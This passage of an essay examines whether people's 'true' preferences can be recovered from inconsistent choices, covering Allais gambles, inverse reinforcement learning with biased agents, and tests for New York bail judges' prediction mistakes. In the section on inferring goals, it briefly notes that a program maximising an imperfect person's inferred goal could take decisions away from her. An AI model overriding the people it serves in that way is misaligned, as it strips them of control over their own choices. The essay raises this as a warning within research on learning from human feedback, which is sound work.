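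Infante and colleagues explain why the comparison is still appealing. Expected utility theory predicts many choices fairly well, since people generally like larger prizes and better odds, and prospect theory predicts them better by adding a few parameters. A theory can predict choices well without describing how people reach them, and in that case the added parameters only measure the first theory's errors. But because the first theory predicts so many choices, it is natural to read it as the person's reasoning and the added parameters as interference.

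The objection does not apply to patients who have the facts wrong. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed inferring people's beliefs from their bets and correcting those that disagree with known frequencies. For example, someone might bet as though a coin must land tails after five heads in a row. He may well believe this, and we can ask him. We can say he is wrong about the coin without a theory of his inner preferences.

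A better defence of the correction is that a person can know the odds and still misjudge what a gamble is worth. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this idea by removing the risk. He described lotteries as sets of 100 boxes containing money. In the ordinary version, the participant receives the contents of one box drawn at random. In the other, which he called a mirror, the participant receives the average of all the boxes for certain. If ten boxes hold $25 each and the rest are empty, the mirror is worth exactly $2.50. Participants misjudged mirrors in much the same way as lotteries, as though they were distorting probabilities, even though mirrors involve no chance. Those who showed the pattern strongly in one kind of task tended to show it in the other. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty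 of valuing complicated things and has little to do with attitudes to risk.

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) disputed this in a comment on the paper. They reanalysed Oprea's data and found that many participants had made errors on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the familiar pattern appeared in lotteries and largely disappeared in mirrors. They argued that the similarity came mostly from people who had not understood how mirrors differed from lotteries.

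Even if Oprea is right, the doctor can't tell from his result alone which of a patient's two answers should change. We can measure the error in someone's valuation of a mirror because a mirror has a correct value in dollars, just as an electricity tariff has a correct annual cost, but Gamble 2 has no such value. If confusion explains why the patient prefers Gamble 1, removing it still leaves open how much more he wants $2,500,000 than $500,000, which the doctor needs to know to choose between the answers.

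### Savage changes his mind

If the patient could wake up and think again, he might settle the matter himself, as Savage did. When Savage first saw the gambles, he chose 1 and 4, which violated his own axioms. He then imagined a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. Whichever gamble he takes, tickets 12 to 100 pay $500,000 in Situation 1 and nothing in Situation 2, so he reasoned that they could not matter to either choice. Gambles 1 and 3 both pay $500,000 on each of the remaining eleven tickets, while Gambles 2 and 4 both pay $2,500,000 on ten of them and nothing on one.

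So he asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, and decided he would not. He therefore switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he admitted he still felt an intuitive attraction to his first choices.

Infante and colleagues do not object to Savage deciding this way, but they doubt that he found the one correct answer. The choice among the eleven tickets was a third situation, and it gave him a third preference alongside the two that already conflicted. He trusted this one more than the others and used it to settle the conflict. Someone else could begin with Situation 2, where a 10 per cent chance feels much like an 11 per cent chance and the larger prize is five times the smaller. That person might keep Gamble 4 and give up Gamble 1.

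Savage's method can also disagree with the formula. Suppose someone has a U of 1.2 and the decision weights used above. He first chooses Gambles 1 and 4. When he is then offered ten chances in eleven of the larger prize, he gives them a weight of 0.724, so the gamble is worth about 0.87 to him and he prefers the certain $500,000, as Savage did. On reflection, he switches to Gambles 1 and 3. The formula assigns him Gambles 2 and 4 because his U is above 1.1. The two methods disagree in this way for any U between 1.1 and about 1.38. By the standards of Bleichrodt and colleagues, his revised choices are consistent but still biased, because the certainty of the $500,000 also influenced his choice in the third situation.

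Savage was an unusual subject, since he had written the axioms. Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, asked students to choose in Allais's problem, gave them one written argument for the axiom that the usual choices violate and one against it, and then asked them to choose again. The correction assumes that patients would accept the axiom if they thought about it, but most of the students who had violated it stood by their choice after reading the arguments. The study was small, the prizes were imaginary, and some students may not have followed the argument.

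Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) obtained a more favourable result in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. Their participants first said, with money at stake, which of several rules they wanted their decisions to follow. The rules included transitivity and the kind of independence at issue in Allais's problem. Participants then chose between lotteries. Where their choices broke a rule they had adopted, the experimenters showed them the conflict and let them change the choice, drop the rule or leave both as they were. Most people wanted the standard rules, and few wanted the contrary rules offered as a check. When a choice and a rule conflicted, participants changed the choice more often than they dropped the rule.

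Slovic and Tversky gave participants an argument for each side, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out that participants' choices clashed with a rule they had already endorsed in general terms. A rule may look more attractive in the abstract than when weighed against a guaranteed half million dollars. Still, Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants were free to drop the rule, and it is hard to deny that many of them regarded their first choices as mistakes.

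When someone revises a choice like this, we learn that they accept the rule and which choice they are now willing to stand by, and that is a good reason to act on the new choice. But, as with the mug, they may have formed the preference only when the conflict forced them to, in which case a formula applied to their first answers had no preference to recover. To tell these possibilities apart, one could randomly assign people to work through the same conflict from different starting points. If people with Savage's first choices end at Gambles 1 and 3 whether they start from the eleven tickets or from Situation 2, they probably did have a preference that their first choices misreported. If their final choices depend on where they started, they more likely formed the preference while working through the conflict.

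### Using the numbers without claiming to find a preference

In *If nudge cannot be applied*, Li, Li and Wakker (2013) argue that the doctor still has to act, using the example of a patient with impaired sight. A treatment has a 90 per cent chance of restoring perfect vision and would otherwise leave him blind. It works only if given at once, and he is unconscious. In an earlier survey he said that he would need a 91 per cent chance of success. Li, Li and Wakker expect that most people would leave him untreated, but they themselves would treat him.

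Their reason is that he answered a probability-equivalence question, and earlier comparisons always found that such questions give higher figures than certainty equivalence. In a variant of the case, 10,000 similar patients give an average of 91 per cent by probability equivalence and 85 per cent by certainty equivalence. Treating the patient is a mistake by one percentage point if 91 is right, while leaving him untreated is a mistake by five if 85 is right. Li and colleagues compare an analyst who trusts the lone answer of 91 to a doctor who declares a disease absent because he never tested for it. They assume only transitivity and that a greater chance of the better outcome is preferable, not the whole of expected utility theory, so objections to the theory's more demanding axioms don't affect their argument.

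Li and colleagues are right that withholding treatment is also a decision and that the doctor is responsible for it. But comparing one point with five assumes that the patient has a true figure. If his view depends on how someone asks him, he has none, and the calculation becomes a sensible compromise between two conflicting reports. Li and colleagues expect people who deny that true preferences exist to follow the stated answer and leave the patient untreated. That doesn't follow, because a doctor can doubt that there is a true figure and still think 88 is a reasonable one to act on.

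Infante and colleagues call this more modest practice regularisation, which means making inconsistent data fit a model for practical use without claiming to recover a hidden truth. They compare it to an economist studying unemployment with a model in which every job seeker has one home. Some real job seekers have two homes or none, so she assigns each of them one address by a more or less arbitrary rule, without supposing that she has discovered where they really live. A doctor who needs consistent numbers to compare treatments can likewise use the corrected utilities.

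The 2001 proposal supports both readings. Bleichrodt and colleagues write of biases and "true preferences", but in passages that Infante and colleagues and Sugden quote, they also attribute inconsistencies to "deficiencies in our measurement instruments" and concede that "the very existence of true underlying preferences" is controversial. Sugden finds regularisation the more consistent interpretation. He points out that their examples concern public health care, where officials must divide a budget among classes of patients. Officials who consult citizens' answers are trying to be guided by them, which is the opposite of paternalism, and the officials need help when those answers conflict. They can then openly adopt expected utility theory as a standard for their own decisions, without assuming that any citizen made an error. Sugden defends this as coherent, although he prefers his own proposal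 about opportunities.

That justification is weaker for the single unconscious patient. An official has a reason to weigh risks in the same way across thousands of cases, whatever any one citizen thinks. The patient's doctor is trying to do what he would want, and health budget constraints don't help her work that out. She may still use the formula if she has nothing better, but she should check whether the recommended treatment changes when U, or the weight on losses, varies within its margin of error. If it does, the survey doesn't settle which treatment to choose, and she needs some other reason, such as what his family knows about him or how bad the outcome would be if each treatment went wrong.

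## Inferring the goals of a person who gives in to temptation

The doctor's formula starts from survey answers, but before ratings and comparisons became the usual form of human feedback, some AI researchers tried a similar correction on people's actions. They worked in a field called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. In the inverse problem, the program observes someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the two aims Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell had for this method in 2000: to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents a goal to pursue.

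The program needs a theory of how people get from goals to actions. The usual theory applies the logistic rule to whole sequences of actions, which assumes that people do what is best for them apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, objected with the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A program could predict every cigarette and still be wrong about what the smoker values. They built a learner that allows for false beliefs and temptation.

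### A walk past the doughnut shop

In one example, a simulated diner called Alice walks through a small grid of streets. She takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Her route is a poor way to get either meal, because she never reaches the café and an identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started.

Evans and colleagues explain the walk by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only

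1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so a person takes $100 today instead. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 counts as about $3.23 and the $110 as about $3.44, so the same person would rather wait for the larger sum. A consistent person can discount the future too, but by a fixed proportion per step, and then the mere passage of time never reverses a preference.

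Suppose the café meal is worth 10 to Alice and a doughnut 6, again with k = 1. At the start, the nearest doughnut shop is five steps away, the one on her route to the café is six, and the café is eight. The nearest doughnut counts as 1 and the café meal as 1.11, so she sets out for the café. When she is one step from the shop on her route and three from the café, the doughnut counts as 3 and the meal as 2.5, so she stops for the doughnut. Evans and colleagues call a diner like Alice "naive" because she does not foresee the switch. A "sophisticated" diner, Beth, foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

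The learner considers many possible diners, with different tastes, beliefs, degrees of impatience and rates of random error, and calculates how likely each would be to take Alice's path. If Alice knows the streets and makes few random errors, the best explanation is that she is naive and values the café more than the doughnuts, though not much more. With the numbers above, her walk fits any value for the café between 9 and 12. Below 9 she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and above 12 she would have walked past the other doughnut shop.

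Changing the learner's theory of how people choose can reverse the goal it infers. Evans and colleagues considered three trips on which a diner ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by a long detour. A learner that assumes consistency infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. A learner that allows for temptation puts the probability that the diner prefers the café at 0.59. Of 50 people shown the same trips, 54 per cent also said the diner preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but an even split is within their reported margin of 7 percentage points. If each person gave one answer, the usual 95 per cent margin would be about 14 points. The result does show that many people don't simply equate what someone chooses most often with what that person prefers.

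Other experiments by Evans and colleagues suggest that observers need some background before they think of temptation. People who had already seen the diner go to the café on two earlier trips rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation of the walk. Without that history, people writing their own explanations more often supposed that the diner hadn't known about the nearer shop or preferred the second one. The learner gave its highest scores to the same three explanations as the people did. This is good evidence that its inferences resemble those of human observers, but the observers could be wrong about the diner. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority.

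To infer what Alice "really" prefers from the fitted model, the learner drops the discounting and keeps the utilities, much as Bleichrodt and colleagues dropped the decision weights. The café then wins by 10 to 6. But Alice could still discount and be consistent. If she reduced the value of a meal by 5 per cent for every step, she would choose the café from the start and stick to it, while at 25 per cent she would do the same with doughnuts. To say which meal she would choose without her weakness, one must first decide how much a patient Alice should care about waiting.

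### One path with two unknowns

Evans and colleagues could infer a preference from the walk because they considered only a few ways a diner might decide. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, remove that restriction. They describe a person by a reward function, which is the goal, and a planner, which turns the goal into actions and includes any biases. They assume the observer already knows the person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

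Even then, the observer cannot rule out any goal. Whatever goal one assigns to Alice, there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly her behaviour. Her behaviour limits only which goals go with which planners. At least three readings of her walk are possible:

| Reading | Goal | Planner | Help that would suit her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loves vegetables but is weak | Café above doughnuts | Gives too much weight to whatever is close | A route that avoids the doughnut shop |
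| She loves doughnuts and made an idle plan | Doughnuts above café | Sets out without much thought and decides on the way | Directions to the nearer doughnut shop |
| She has no settled ranking | Neither above the other | Takes whichever food has her attention | The walk gives no guidance |

Observing more trips would not settle which reading is right, because one can adjust the planner to fit each new trip. Preferring the simplest explanation also gives little reason to reject absurd readings. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a goal and planner together as the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Any goal and planner that fit Alice together reproduce her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Several absurd pairs come close to this minimum. In one, Alice wants nothing and her planner is just a list of what she does. In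 another, her only goal at each moment is to do whatever she does.

The reading that combines a love of vegetables with a weakness for nearby doughnuts probably needs a longer program, because the program has to specify how strong the weakness is in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this at length, but only as a conjecture. They also have a firmer result that doesn't depend on it. A diner who likes the café and generally pursues what she likes behaves identically to one who hates the café and generally pursues what she hates, and turning the first program into the second takes little more than two minus signs. Preferring simpler programs therefore can't even establish whether Alice wants to reach the café or avoid it. Both claims assume a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language in which the intended pair was very short.

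People don't interpret a friend's lunch this way, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that this is because they share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because people could not have learned them from behaviour alone. The modest assumption that people mostly pursue what they want rules out the diner who pursues what she hates, but it does not decide between the vegetable lover and the doughnut lover, who both mostly pursue what they want. That requires a more contentious assumption, for example that plans made at a distance express a person's goals better than choices made at the shop door.

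Evidence about how a person reasons might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and believe her cards are stronger, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and believe his are stronger. Calling the bet fits both goals, even though they are opposites. If we could inspect her reasoning and found that she estimated her chances of winning from the cards alone, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented her chance of winning, which is itself a hard problem of interpretation.

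Christiano, the first author of the work on robot clips, had already raised the underlying difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In his "easy" version, the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open. He called the error model "the main affair", because a program that is supposed to choose better than Alice must know which parts of her behaviour to discard. A program that only imitates her can ignore the problem, since a more accurate model of her is always a better one.

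He thought simple error models were good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company. In *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (2017), Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans likewise warned that a model can predict what people do and still be wrong about the preferences behind it. Such an error is harmful if a program then acts on those preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a program maximising the inferred goal of an imperfect person can often score higher on that goal by taking the decision away from them. Under the first reading, it would walk Alice past the doughnuts whatever she said at the door.

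### A known bias and an unknown goal

Even if psychologists had identified Alice's planner, and we knew that she was a naive hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, some ambiguity about her goal would remain. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, an observer who knows the decision procedure still can't fully determine the reward function from behaviour, because one can raise the reward at one point and lower it at another without changing any choice. This is mostly harmless for a consistent chooser, since the adjustments leave the best course of action the same.

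Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that it can matter a great deal for an inconsistent chooser. Their example is a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later have a reward of 30. When he is deciding whether to join, the whole plan seems worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so he joins. At the gym, exercising seems worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he goes home.

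A second member might get a pleasure of 1 from joining, lose 1 by exercising and gain nothing afterwards. He too values joining at 1 and exercising at −1, so he joins and goes home. Even if both men made random slips under the logistic rule, they would make them at the same rate. Without the discounting, the first man should exercise, because his total is 13, but the second should still go home. An observer with unlimited data on this gym and perfect knowledge of the bias could not tell which man should be encouraged to exercise.

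Skalse and Abate show that almost any environment allows such pairs if the observer wants to predict what the person would choose under a sufficiently different form of discounting, which is what purification tries to do. But their result concerns behaviour in one fixed environment, and a change of environment could reveal the difference between the two men. If the gym offered a free class that members had to book one step ahead, the first man would value the booking at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 and make it, while the second would value it at −1/2 and decline. This test works because we assumed we know how both men decide. Without that assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's problem returns, since some other planner would also explain the booking.

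### Learning the bias from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner instead of assuming one. They describe a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A program that attributes this to the wrong bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. Shah and colleagues instead trained a neural network to imitate how simulated walkers planned, then searched for the goals that would make the network reproduce their walks.

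The researchers needed a further assumption to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, and they tried two. In one version, they first trained the network on walkers whose goals they gave it. In the other, they started the network as a nearly rational planner and then trained it on the data. They scored each method by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred goals. Averaged over twelve kinds of walker, the score was 67 per cent for the method that assumed perfect rationality and about 80 for the one that assumed noisy rationality. The network given some goals scored about 90, and the one with the nearly rational start scored about 85. A network with neither scored around zero.

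This near-zero score illustrates the theorem, because the network still predicted the walkers' moves about as accurately as before. The gains elsewhere came with a loss of accuracy, because a neural network plans less precisely than an exact formula. For fully rational walkers, an exact model scored 98 per cent and the learned ones about 87. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, programs would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

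The assumption that we know some of a person's goals is the more promising one for real people, because it holds in cases like the electricity tariffs. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, and we may learn little about someone's weakness for doughnuts from their carelessness about tariffs.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a bias can even make goals easier to infer. In one of their driving examples, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether or not she cares much about speed, so her behaviour does not reveal the preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she cares about speed and stays in lane if she doesn't. In simulations of random decision problems, almost every bias they tested improved the inference at some strength, provided that the program inferring the goals modelled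 the bias correctly. When the program treated a systematically biased person as merely making random errors, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Modelling the right type of bias helped even when the program's estimate of its strength was somewhat wrong.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function. They could have asked volunteers to state their goals, but those statements might also be biased, and the researchers would have no way to tell. Their result is encouraging for anyone who already has reason to accept a particular model of Alice, but it does not provide that reason.

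A rough model of the person might still be good enough to infer their goals. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that specially constructed biases, however small, can make the inferred goal arbitrarily wrong. They also identified assumptions that they consider reasonable, under which the error in the inferred goal is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. If those assumptions hold for people like Alice, better psychology will steadily improve the inference, and we need not worry much about the worst cases.

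*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods, including those that model biases, assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, and it studies people who are still learning. This seems a real improvement, because a diner who is new to the neighbourhood may choose differently next month after learning more about the restaurants, even if they didn't give in to temptation this month.

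### Hidden preferences and missing ones

Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up gives every person a reward function from the beginning, so their theorem can't establish that Alice has no true preference. The theorem would hold even for a robot diner whose programmer had written "café 10, doughnut 6" into its code. Someone watching where the robot walked could not recover those numbers, but the programmer could look them up. The theorem assumes that the observer has only behaviour to go on and that nothing except simplicity limits which planners to consider. If either assumption fails, the goal may be recoverable.

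The claim that no true preference exists rests on different assumptions. One is that Alice's reasons leave the café and the doughnuts unranked, as SuperReasoner's might leave fruit and cake. Another is that a true preference would have to be the same at the start of the walk as at the shop door. If there is no ranking, even a complete scan of Alice's brain would not find one, so the claim does not depend on a lack of evidence. Christiano was considering this possibility when he guessed that progress in cognitive science might lead only to the answer "Your question wasn't well defined."

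If Alice has a hidden preference, we can learn more about it by asking her, or by letting her order lunch the night before and seeing whether she is happy with the choice at noon. If she has no preference, the same questions may lead her to form one, as Savage may have done when he thought about his gambles. But she didn't have that preference when she stopped at the doughnut shop, so she wasn't failing to act on it.

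Critics of purification can't use the theorem as evidence either. Alice's walk is consistent with her having no settled ranking, but a vegetable lover with a weakness would have taken the same path. Her inconsistency alone doesn't show that she has no preference, so anyone who thinks so must argue from her reasons. The simulations can't settle the question, because Shah, Chan and their colleagues gave each simulated person a goal before the experiment began.

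## Bail judges whose mistakes show in recorded outcomes

Courts record some consequences of a judge's decisions, though nobody can look up her goals as one could a simulated diner's. When a New York City judge decides whether to jail a defendant before trial, she is supposed to consider only the risk that he will fail to appear in court. If she releases him, the court records whether he turns up. Her decisions are also labels, like an annotator's. A developer could train a program to copy them, errors included, or first use the recorded outcomes to look for errors.

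Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, devised a test for such errors. It is probably the most convincing use of an economic model to find mistakes in people's decisions, because the analyst doesn't need to know how the judge weighs a defendant's freedom against missed hearings. Bail suits the test unusually well. Decisions about whether to release or jail a convict, by contrast, often involve more than the risk of another offence, as *Man and machine* (2026) notes.

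### Outcomes for released defendants only

Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. A judge who jails 40 people may have picked out 40 who would have fled, perhaps because she noticed something in the courtroom that isn't in the files. She may also have reasons unrelated to risk, such as reluctance to jail the young. In the working-paper version of the article, Rambachan (2022) proved that an analyst can't identify a mistake in any pattern of decisions if the missing outcomes could be anything, or if every recorded trait could affect how bad the judge thinks it is to jail someone. The second case resembles the result about goals and planners, where an observer could fit any goal to Alice's behaviour.

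To limit the first defence, Rambachan used New York's system for assigning cases. Bail judges work shifts on a rotating calendar, so judges in the same courtroom at similar times see similar defendants, almost as if cases were assigned at random. Some judges release more people than others. The outcomes of defendants whom lenient judges released therefore indicate what would have happened if stricter judges had released many of the defendants they jailed.

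To limit the second defence, the analyst assumes that only a few chosen traits, such as race and age, can affect how much the judge minds jailing someone. All other traits can affect only her prediction of whether the defendant will appear. For example, she can think a defendant who has missed several hearings is more likely to miss another, but she can't regard a needless week in jail as less bad for him than for anyone else.

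### A judge with two groups of defendants

Suppose a judge sees 200 defendants of the same race and age. Half have never missed a hearing and half have missed several. Lenient judges see similar defendants, and for simplicity we ignore chance differences between the judges' caseloads.

| | No missed hearings | Several missed hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Released by this judge | 70 | 50 |
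| Of those, failed to appear | 7 (10%) | 20 (40%) |
| Released by lenient judges, per 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Of those, failed to appear | 8 | 35 |
| Highest possible failure rate among those this judge jailed | 20% | 70% |

The last row comes from comparing this judge with lenient judges, who released 95 of every 100 defendants with clean records. Eight of those 95 failed to appear. Even if the other five would all have failed to appear, the total would be 13. Seven of the defendants this judge released failed to appear, so at most six of the 30 she jailed, or 20 per cent, would have done so. The same calculation gives at most 35 of the 50 she jailed from the other group.

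So she jailed people with a failure rate of at most 20 per cent while releasing people with a failure rate of 40 per cent. If she thinks a needless detention is *c* times as bad as a missed hearing, she should release a defendant when his chance of failing to appear is below c/(1 + c). If her predictions are accurate, the average risk can't be above that threshold among the people she releases or below it among those she jails. Her releases therefore imply a threshold of at least 40 per cent, which makes *c* at least two thirds, but her detentions imply one of at most 20 per cent, which makes *c* at most a quarter, so no value of *c* fits both.

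Private information doesn't justify her decisions, because the averages already include the effect of whatever she noticed in court. If she had released the 30 jailed defendants with clean records and jailed 30 randomly chosen released defendants from the other group instead, she would have prevented about 12 failures and caused at most six, with the same number of people in jail.

Formally, the test is whether the judge's decisions could maximise expected utility, the standard that was so problematic for the patient's gambles. But this example hardly depends on the disputed parts of expected utility theory. We need only assume that fewer missed hearings are better when the same number of people are in jail and it is equally bad to jail someone from either group.

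### The 25 busiest judges

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, each of whom heard at least 5,000. The records describe defendants in such detail that he would have had only about four cases for each combination of traits, so he used a program trained on other judges' cases to sort defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. The program was only roughly accurate, rating a released defendant who failed to appear as riskier than one who appeared about 69% of the time. This makes judges' mistakes harder to detect but does not create false evidence of them, because the test compares actual rates of failure to appear, or bounds on them, within each band.

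He tried four assumptions about which traits could affect a judge's preferences. After he allowed for the risk of false alarms when testing 25 people at once, the results were as follows:

| Traits that could affect preferences | Judges who failed the test |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| Race | 24% |
| Race and age | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge was a felony | 32% |

The article's headline figure of "at least 20%" therefore means at least five of these 25 judges. The main sample had 265 judges, and the busiest ones may not be typical. The felony version found the most mistakes, even though giving judges more possible reasons should make their decisions easier to excuse. This is probably because Rambachan formed new risk bands for each version, so the four tests did not compare exactly the same groups.

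Passing the test is weak evidence that a judge decides well. A judge can pass three of the versions even if she treats Black and white defendants differently out of prejudice, provided that she ranks people of the same race consistently by risk. When a jailed defendant's outcome can't be determined, the test also resolves the uncertainty in her favor. An earlier study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges in New York with a prediction program, but it pooled the judges' decisions. Rambachan points out that pooling required assuming that all judges had the same preferences and private information. He avoided that assumption by testing each judge separately.

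The judges who failed seemed to treat defendants as more alike than they were. Their largest errors all involved the two lowest or the two highest risk bands, and most involved Black defendants. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) report that every judge passed when they tested only the middle bands. They also estimated a bound on the share of decisions that were mistaken. For the median judge among those who failed before the correction for false alarms, it was about 31 per cent when preferences could depend on race and age, and about 24 per cent when they could depend on race and charge.

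Rambachan describes these judges as acting "as-if" their beliefs responded too little to the evidence. Infante and colleagues objected to similar language about gamblers who had never tried to calculate an expected utility. Nobody asked the judges for probabilities either, so we don't know whether they misjudged the risk, overlooked part of the file or decided by habit. But a judge who ranks defendants badly causes more missed hearings or more needless detentions, whereas the patient who took Gamble 1 lost nothing anyone could measure.

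### Replacing some decisions or all of them

Rambachan then simulated replacing the decisions of the judges who had failed with those of a program. He compared the two using many values of *c*. Because the jailed defendants' outcomes are partly unknown, he compared the lowest social welfare consistent with the data in each case.

When the program decided only the cases in the lowest and highest risk bands and left the rest to the judge, the result was at least as good as when the judge decided alone at every value of *c*, and up to 20 per cent better at some. When the program decided every case, the result was better at most values of *c*. But when a needless detention counted between 0.3 and 0.8 times as much as a missed hearing, full automation brought no improvement or made things worse, and could lower welfare by as much as 25 per cent. One likely reason is that the judges knew useful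 things about the defendants in the middle bands that were not in the program's data.

This is good evidence for correcting particular decisions, but not for replacing judges altogether. The simulation also assumes that judges would follow the program exactly. Rambachan and Ludwig say that such tools are meant to assist judges, who would still make the final decision. They also say that New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the same errors may not occur today.

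### A reason the analyst left out

The judge in the example looks mistaken only if we assume that a needless detention is equally bad in both groups. Suppose many of the defendants with several missed hearings look after small children. They miss court more often because they can't find anyone to mind the children, and the judge thinks it is worse to jail a parent than someone who lives alone. She might then release people from that group when their risk is below 50 per cent, but release the others only when it is below 15 per cent. These thresholds fit every number in the table, and under them her decisions would not be a mistake.

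Rambachan and Ludwig raise this concern themselves. Court data do not include family circumstances, which a judge may learn about at the hearing. These circumstances would threaten the findings if they made defendants more likely to miss court and also made the judge more reluctant to jail them. The results are therefore evidence that the judge predicts inaccurately, cares about traits that aren't on the analyst's list, or both, but the data alone can't show which.

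Rambachan suggests three ways to defend the list. An analyst can follow earlier research, appeal to law or social norms about what judges ought to consider, or try several lists and see whether the result changes. The third way is useful, and the findings held up fairly well across the four lists he tried. But all four used traits from the court's records, so none could include the children.

An appeal to the law is a stronger argument, though it changes what "mistake" means. If judges may consider only the risk that a defendant won't appear in court, a judge who spares parents from jail has broken a rule, even if she predicted every risk correctly. The city may have good grounds to overrule her, because a judge acts for the public, which may hold her to a standard she rejects. But the city would then be enforcing its own standard, which is not preference purification.

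The choice of outcome also involves a value judgement. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed hearings, the share of judges who failed rose to at least 64 per cent. When they treated missed hearings, non-violent crimes and violent crimes as separate outcomes, the share was at least 20 per cent. The relevant figure depends on what the city wants its judges to prevent.

### Adding the trade-off after training

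A bail decision combines a prediction with a view about which errors are worse, and Rambachan's test has to separate the two afterwards. A developer can keep them separate from the start, and Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that doing so can also produce a more useful model.

Autor and colleagues began with the diagnosis of pneumonia from chest X-rays. A missed case may be fatal, while a false alarm is mostly an inconvenience, so a hospital might consider a missed case 99 times as bad. Developers often build such a ratio into the loss, the penalty that a model learns to minimise during training. The researchers compared this with training on an ordinary loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, and applying the ratio to the predictions afterwards. They tested both methods on chest X-rays and on a standard collection of everyday images, with five training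 runs for each comparison.

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower average penalty in every comparison, even though the penalty was calculated with the hospital's own ratio. The reduction was about 7 per cent for pneumonia and ranged from 1.4 per cent for another lung condition to 27 per cent for pictures of cats. The final classifications improved less. Their usefulness, scored with the same ratio, rose by about 6 per cent for pneumonia but did not rise for two of the other chest conditions.

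To see why the ratio can interfere with learning, take a simplified case with only two possible answers, pneumonia or no pneumonia. If the true probability of pneumonia is q, the weighted loss makes the best output

99q / (99q + 1 − q).

The model's answer is about 92 per cent for a patient with a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia and 99 per cent for a patient with a 50 per cent chance. The second patient is five times as likely to be ill, but a model that learns to tell them apart hardly changes its answer and so gains little. Under the ordinary loss, its answers would be 10 and 50 per cent, and it would gain much more from learning the difference. The hospital can then apply its ratio by treating anyone whose risk is above 1 per cent as a possible case.

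The ratio still has to be used at some stage. When Autor and colleagues left the ordinary model's predictions unadjusted, it did worse than the model trained with the ratio. They also note that weighting might help in some tasks because it increases the reward for learning at very extreme probabilities. Their experiments covered only classification with one class weighted heavily, so we can't assume that the result holds for reward models trained on comparisons. They circulated the study as a working paper without peer review.

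Keeping the two parts separate also lets a second hospital that considers a missed case only 20 times as bad use the same probabilities with a different cut-off, and it lets doctors argue about the ratio without retraining anything. Anyone can check the probabilities against later diagnoses, but no diagnosis can show that 99 is the right ratio. If the hospital got that number from a survey, it may depend on how the question was asked, as the patient's utilities did.

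The same approach could work for human feedback. If, before deciding on bail, each judge had written down the chance that the defendant would fail to appear, an analyst could have compared her predictions for released defendants with what happened. A judge who wrote "40 per cent, but he has two small children" would have given her reason for the release, so the analyst would not need to infer from the release that she had misread the risk.

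### When outputs have a true quality

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes research on systematic errors in human feedback. It lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes. Its proposals include giving more weight to confident raters, pooling several people's answers and letting raters discuss their views first. The agenda assumes that the AI outputs have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can see it immediately.

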